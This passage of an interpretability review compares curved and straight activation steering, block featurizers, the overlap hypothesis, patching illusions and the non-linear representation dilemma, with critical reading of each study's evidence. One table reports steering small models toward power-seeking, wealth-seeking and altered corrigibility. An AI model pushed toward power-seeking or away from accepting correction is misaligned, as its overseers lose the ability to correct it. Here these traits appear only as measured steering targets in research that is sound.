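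### When steering one quantity changes another

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity that a model has to infer from its prompt. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly matched that distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100 and the mean ranging from 300 to 700, the activations formed a curve.

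Sarfati and colleagues then steered last-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. Along the straight path, the output distribution reached a mean of 500 but was much too wide. Along the curve, the mean changed while the spread stayed close to 100. Steering along the difference between two linear probes, one for 300 and one for 700, also widened the output. Moving gradually through a series of probes kept the spread about right, but only between 300 and 500.

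The mean being a continuous quantity does not by itself explain this failure. The model computes the logits from the last layer's activations with only a normalisation and a weighted sum. If the normalisation made no difference, averaging two activations would average their logits. If the logits also described the normal distributions exactly, averaging those for means of 300 and 700 would give a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, so following the straight line would not widen the distribution. The widening must therefore come from the normalisation or from logits that are inaccurate far from the mean.

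The model also produced wide distributions without any steering. When the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the mean of the model's output adjusted quickly, but the distribution widened and took about 300 more numbers to narrow again. A wide output is therefore normal for this model when it is uncertain. Straight-line steering moved activations off the curve for a standard deviation of 100, but not necessarily out of the set of activations the model produces naturally.

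### Steering behaviour and style

Weekdays and means have an obvious order. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, tested curved paths on traits that people might actually want to control, such as a tendency to seek power or a humorous style. Their method uses polynomial kernel PCA, which in effect adds products of an activation's coordinates as further coordinates. With degree 2, an activation (*h*₁, *h*₂) also gets *h*₁², *h*₁*h*₂ and *h*₂². A straight step in this larger space corresponds to a curved path in the original one. The method has four steps:

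1. Reduce the larger space to its main components, and average the activations with and without the trait.
2. Move the current activation in the direction from one average to the other.
3. Find an ordinary activation that approximately corresponds to the new point.
4. Add back whatever part of the original activation the reduction had lost.

Raval and colleagues compared this with adding the difference between the two averages in the original space. For the first four traits in the table, the score is the rise in the probability of choosing the matching answer to a two-choice question. For the other four, it is the rise in a language model's rating of the trait out of 100. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction.

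| Trait | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Corrigible | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
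| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

The curved method won ten of the sixteen comparisons in the table, lost five and tied one, which doesn't support the abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms" the straight one. It won seven of the eight comparisons on two-way questions but only three of the eight on free text. On Llama, straight-line steering raised rudeness more than three times as much as curved steering did.

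The curved method's wins don't establish that the traits are curved either. The straight method adds the same vector to every activation, whereas the curved one adapts the direction and size of the change to the current activation. Raval and colleagues give this adaptation as a reason for the curved method's success, but it could help even if each trait were a direction whose best steering strength varied between inputs.

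Their artificial data isolate the effect of curvature better. They placed two classes on patches of a sphere in a 512-dimensional space and varied the sphere's radius. The two methods did about equally well on large, almost flat spheres, but on small ones straight-line steering carried points far off the surface, and the gap between the methods grew with steering strength.

Straight-line steering should work well between close values on a circle and fail between distant ones, because a short arc is nearly straight. On an evenly spaced circle of weekdays, for example, the midpoint between Tuesday and Thursday lies in the same direction from the centre as Wednesday, at 0.62 of the distance. A network that responds mainly to angle would treat it as Wednesday. Averaging over all pairs hides the difference between close and distant values.

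### Steering with blocks

With a block-sparse featurizer, a researcher can also steer by changing the coordinates within a block. Fel and colleagues tried this on SDXL, which generates images from text by removing noise in steps. They asked for a pretzel and fixed the pretzel block at a chosen value during four of these steps. Different values produced different kinds of pretzel. For hats, men and cups of coffee, they fitted a grid to the values that occur naturally in the relevant block and generated an image at each grid point. Nearby points gave similar images. These images suggest that a position within a block has a visual meaning, but the researchers showed only examples and did not measure whether steering along single directions would work less well.

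*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* reports experiments on redirecting the robot model MolmoAct2 from the object named in its instruction to another object on the table. The researchers searched for a small set of blocks or SAE features on some episodes, then tested the same set on others. When they changed the representation of the noun, an average of 2.15 blocks achieved 83.8% of the effect of replacing whole activations, and an average of 3.50 SAE features achieved 81.9%. At a late layer that represents the target's position, one block achieved 99.7% and one SAE feature 98.2%, so a single direction was almost as good as a block there. The SAE did better than the blocks in the edits to the camera image described earlier.

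Those tests measured only the model's first predicted movements. In a further test, the robot had to pick up the other object and put it in a basket while the changes to the noun stayed in place throughout. The researchers ran 60 trials with each method. The robot completed the task in 93.3% of trials with blocks and 75.0% with SAE features. This is the clearest practical advantage for blocks so far, although the trials used only three pairs of objects. The blocks also changed more coordinates, about seven on average compared with 2.5 for the SAE.

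### Overlap as a rival explanation

Steering can also go wrong even if every concept is a direction. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the assumption that concepts are linear but drops the requirement that independent concepts be perpendicular, because superposition makes some overlap unavoidable.

In this account, the difference between an ordinary activation and one that expresses the target concept is a sum of several concept vectors. Suppose the difference is (2, 0), the sum of the target concept (1, 1) and another concept (1, −1), whose second coordinates cancel out. A steering vector estimated from many other inputs will usually miss this ideal direction slightly. It might be (2, 0.5), which leans towards the target concept, or (2, −0.5), which leans towards the other concept. Both are 14 degrees from the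 ideal direction, but the first should bring out the target concept sooner.

In higher dimensions, the ideal direction is the axis of a cylinder, and the possible errors point outwards from it, some favouring the target and others suppressing it. Gao and colleagues argue that one can measure the size of the error for a given input but cannot predict whether its direction is helpful. When concepts outnumber dimensions, many mixtures of concepts add up to the same difference vector, just as three lines in a plane allow several decompositions of one activation.

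The experiments used 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. One prediction was tested by shrinking the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each input's own difference vector. The target concept then appeared only at higher steering strengths, and the text also stayed coherent up to higher strengths. This agrees with the hypothesis, but shrinking one part of a vector shortens the whole vector, so any account would predict some of the weakening.

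They also compared pairs of inputs. If the difference vector determined which errors help, inputs with similar difference vectors should respond to the same steering vector at similar strengths. The correlation was −0.034, which is indistinguishable from zero. This shows that something other than the difference vector determines the outcome, but it doesn't show that overlap is the cause, since curvature or noisy measurements could also remove the correlation.

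Overlap and curvature can occur together, because curved concepts in superposition also overlap. The two explanations predict different patterns of steering failure. If curvature is the cause, failures should be concentrated in concepts with a curved arrangement, occur mainly on long straight paths and largely disappear when the path follows the curve. If overlap is the cause, steering should be just as unreliable for a plain yes-or-no concept, and failures should vary between inputs in ways the curve doesn't explain. The smooth transitions between weekdays and between means are easier to explain with curvature. For traits such as humour and rudeness, where neither method is consistently better, the evidence doesn't favour either explanation.

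### Changing behaviour through a dormant pathway

In activation patching, researchers copy part of an activation from one input, the donor, into the activation for another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that copying along a direction can produce the donor's answer even when the network does not store the relevant information along that direction.

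In a simple example, a network returns its input *x*. Its hidden layer has three neurons with the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second neuron's value plus the third's. The output therefore comes entirely from neuron 3. Neuron 1 also holds *x* but has no influence on the output. Neuron 2 is dormant because its value is always zero, but changing that value would change the output.

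Now copy along the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2, which is (1, 1, 0) scaled to length one. The original input is 1 and the donor is 5:

1. The original activation is (1, 0, 1) and the donor's is (5, 0, 5).
2. Along the chosen direction, they differ only because neuron 1 differs.
3. Copying the donor's value adds half of that difference to neuron 1 and half to neuron 2, which gives (3, 2, 1).
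4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly the donor's answer.

The intervention works perfectly, although the network normally doesn't use this direction to produce its answer. Neuron 1 contains information about the input, and copying the activation along this direction transfers that information to neuron 2, which affects the output. Removing neuron 1 from the direction leaves only neuron 2, which is zero for both inputs, so copying it changes nothing.

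Makelov and colleagues found similar behaviour in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. In one feed-forward layer, they trained a direction so that copying the activation along it from one sentence to another would transfer the answer. This had a considerable effect, even though copying the whole layer's activation did not. Most of the effect disappeared once they removed the part of the direction that the following weights ignore. They also described a success in a place where an earlier analysis of the model's circuit had indicated the information would be.

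Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that explanations most people would consider correct can also count as illusions under this definition. A simple network shows how removing the ignored part can mislead. Suppose neuron 1 holds *x*, neuron 2 holds *s*, and the output is their sum. With *x* = 1 and *s* = 1 in the original and *x* = 5 and *s* = 3 in the donor, copying neuron 1 gives 5 + 1 = 6, as it should. But part of that neuron's direction is (½, −½), which the output ignores because it doesn't change the sum. Removing that part leaves (½, ½), and copying along it transfers both quantities and gives 8, so the check would reject the correct explanation.

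Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions in GPT-2 were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Both sides' arguments remain relevant, because the three-neuron network proves that getting the expected behaviour is not enough, and the reply shows that removing the ignored part is not a reliable test of whether an explanation is wrong.

An explanation restricted to natural activations would have excluded (3, 2, 1), because this network only produces activations of the form (*x*, 0, *x*). But banning all unnatural activations would go too far. Interventions are useful partly because they create combinations that don't occur naturally, such as the weekday from one sentence with the month from another. A more workable check is whether each concept's own part stays natural.

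### Matching any algorithm to any network

The three-neuron illusion needs only a single direction, but more flexible definitions of a concept create a bigger problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers use a map to translate activations into the algorithm's variables, replace one variable's value with its value from another input, and translate the result back into an activation. They then check whether the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

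Most studies require the map to be linear, usually a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a limit, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any algorithm can be mapped onto any network. The idea of the proof is easiest to see with the 49 weekday questions that Engels and colleagues used:

1. Each question normally produces a different activation, so a sufficiently flexible map can tell from the activation which question it was.
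2. Once the map knows the question, it can calculate whatever variables the proposed algorithm has. For one algorithm this might be the sum of the two numbers. For another it might be the number of days to count backwards.
3. A researcher replaces one of these variables with its value from another question.
4. The map must now turn the changed variables into an activation. It can choose any activation for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. One exists as long as the layer can lead to every possible answer.

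Every such test succeeds, whichever algorithm the researcher proposed, because the map itself carries out the algorithm and uses the network only to output the answer. A rotation can't do this because it applies the same rigid transformation to every activation, so it can't handle each question differently.

Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, using the same kind of name-completion task as Makelov and colleagues. These models can't do the task, yet the interventions produced the predicted answer 100% of the time. Anyone who saw only that score would conclude that the model had learned the algorithm.

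This is a dilemma for research on curved concepts. Allowing only linear maps protects against trivial matches, but it also rules out accounts in which the variable is, for example, the angle on a circle. Allowing any non-linear map admits those accounts, but also every false one. Researchers could allow maps of intermediate complexity, but more complex maps are usually more accurate, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

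### What would make the test meaningful again

One remedy is to fix the shape before testing it. A circle, defined by a centre, a plane and a radius, can fail to fit the average activations for each value, whereas a smooth curve with as much freedom as there are averages always fits. Even a curve that passes through the weekday averages in a shuffled order will produce the right day at each one, so that result doesn't support any particular order. Kantamneni and Tegmark's number helix passed a stricter test, since its formula was fixed and fitting it to shuffled numbers destroyed its effect.

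*Manifold Steering* suggests fitting manifolds to naturally occurring activations to exclude the trivial matches that Sutter and colleagues describe. This helps because the map is restricted to points on a surface that researchers fitted without looking at intervention results, so they can no longer pick a convenient activation for each predicted answer. The protection is only partial, because the researchers still used the correct answers to group the activations and order the groups.

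Tests on new values are stricter. A researcher could fit the curve without the average for Wednesday, move halfway along it from Tuesday to Thursday and see whether the model answers "Wednesday". A straight line may also pass this test if the values are close together, so the omitted stretch should be long enough for the line and the curve to separate. Sarfati and colleagues similarly estimated the probe for a mean of 350 from those for 300 and 400, and the estimate closely resembled the probe they had trained for 350. New inputs are a weaker test than new values. The robot study's blocks and features worked on unseen episodes, which shows that they weren't tied to particular images, but a flexible map that has learned to do the task by itself could also succeed on unseen inputs.

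Running the same procedure on a model with random weights provides a control. If it works equally well there, its success on the trained model is not evidence of what that model has learned. The gap between the two scores is therefore more informative than either score alone.

Finally, a measure of simplicity can penalise flexible maps. Fel and colleagues used description length to compare blocks with single directions, and it could be extended to count the bits needed to specify the map as well as its errors. A lookup table with an entry for every question would then need far more bits than a circle. This makes the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy explicit, but the result still depends on how one encodes the map and how much error one allows.
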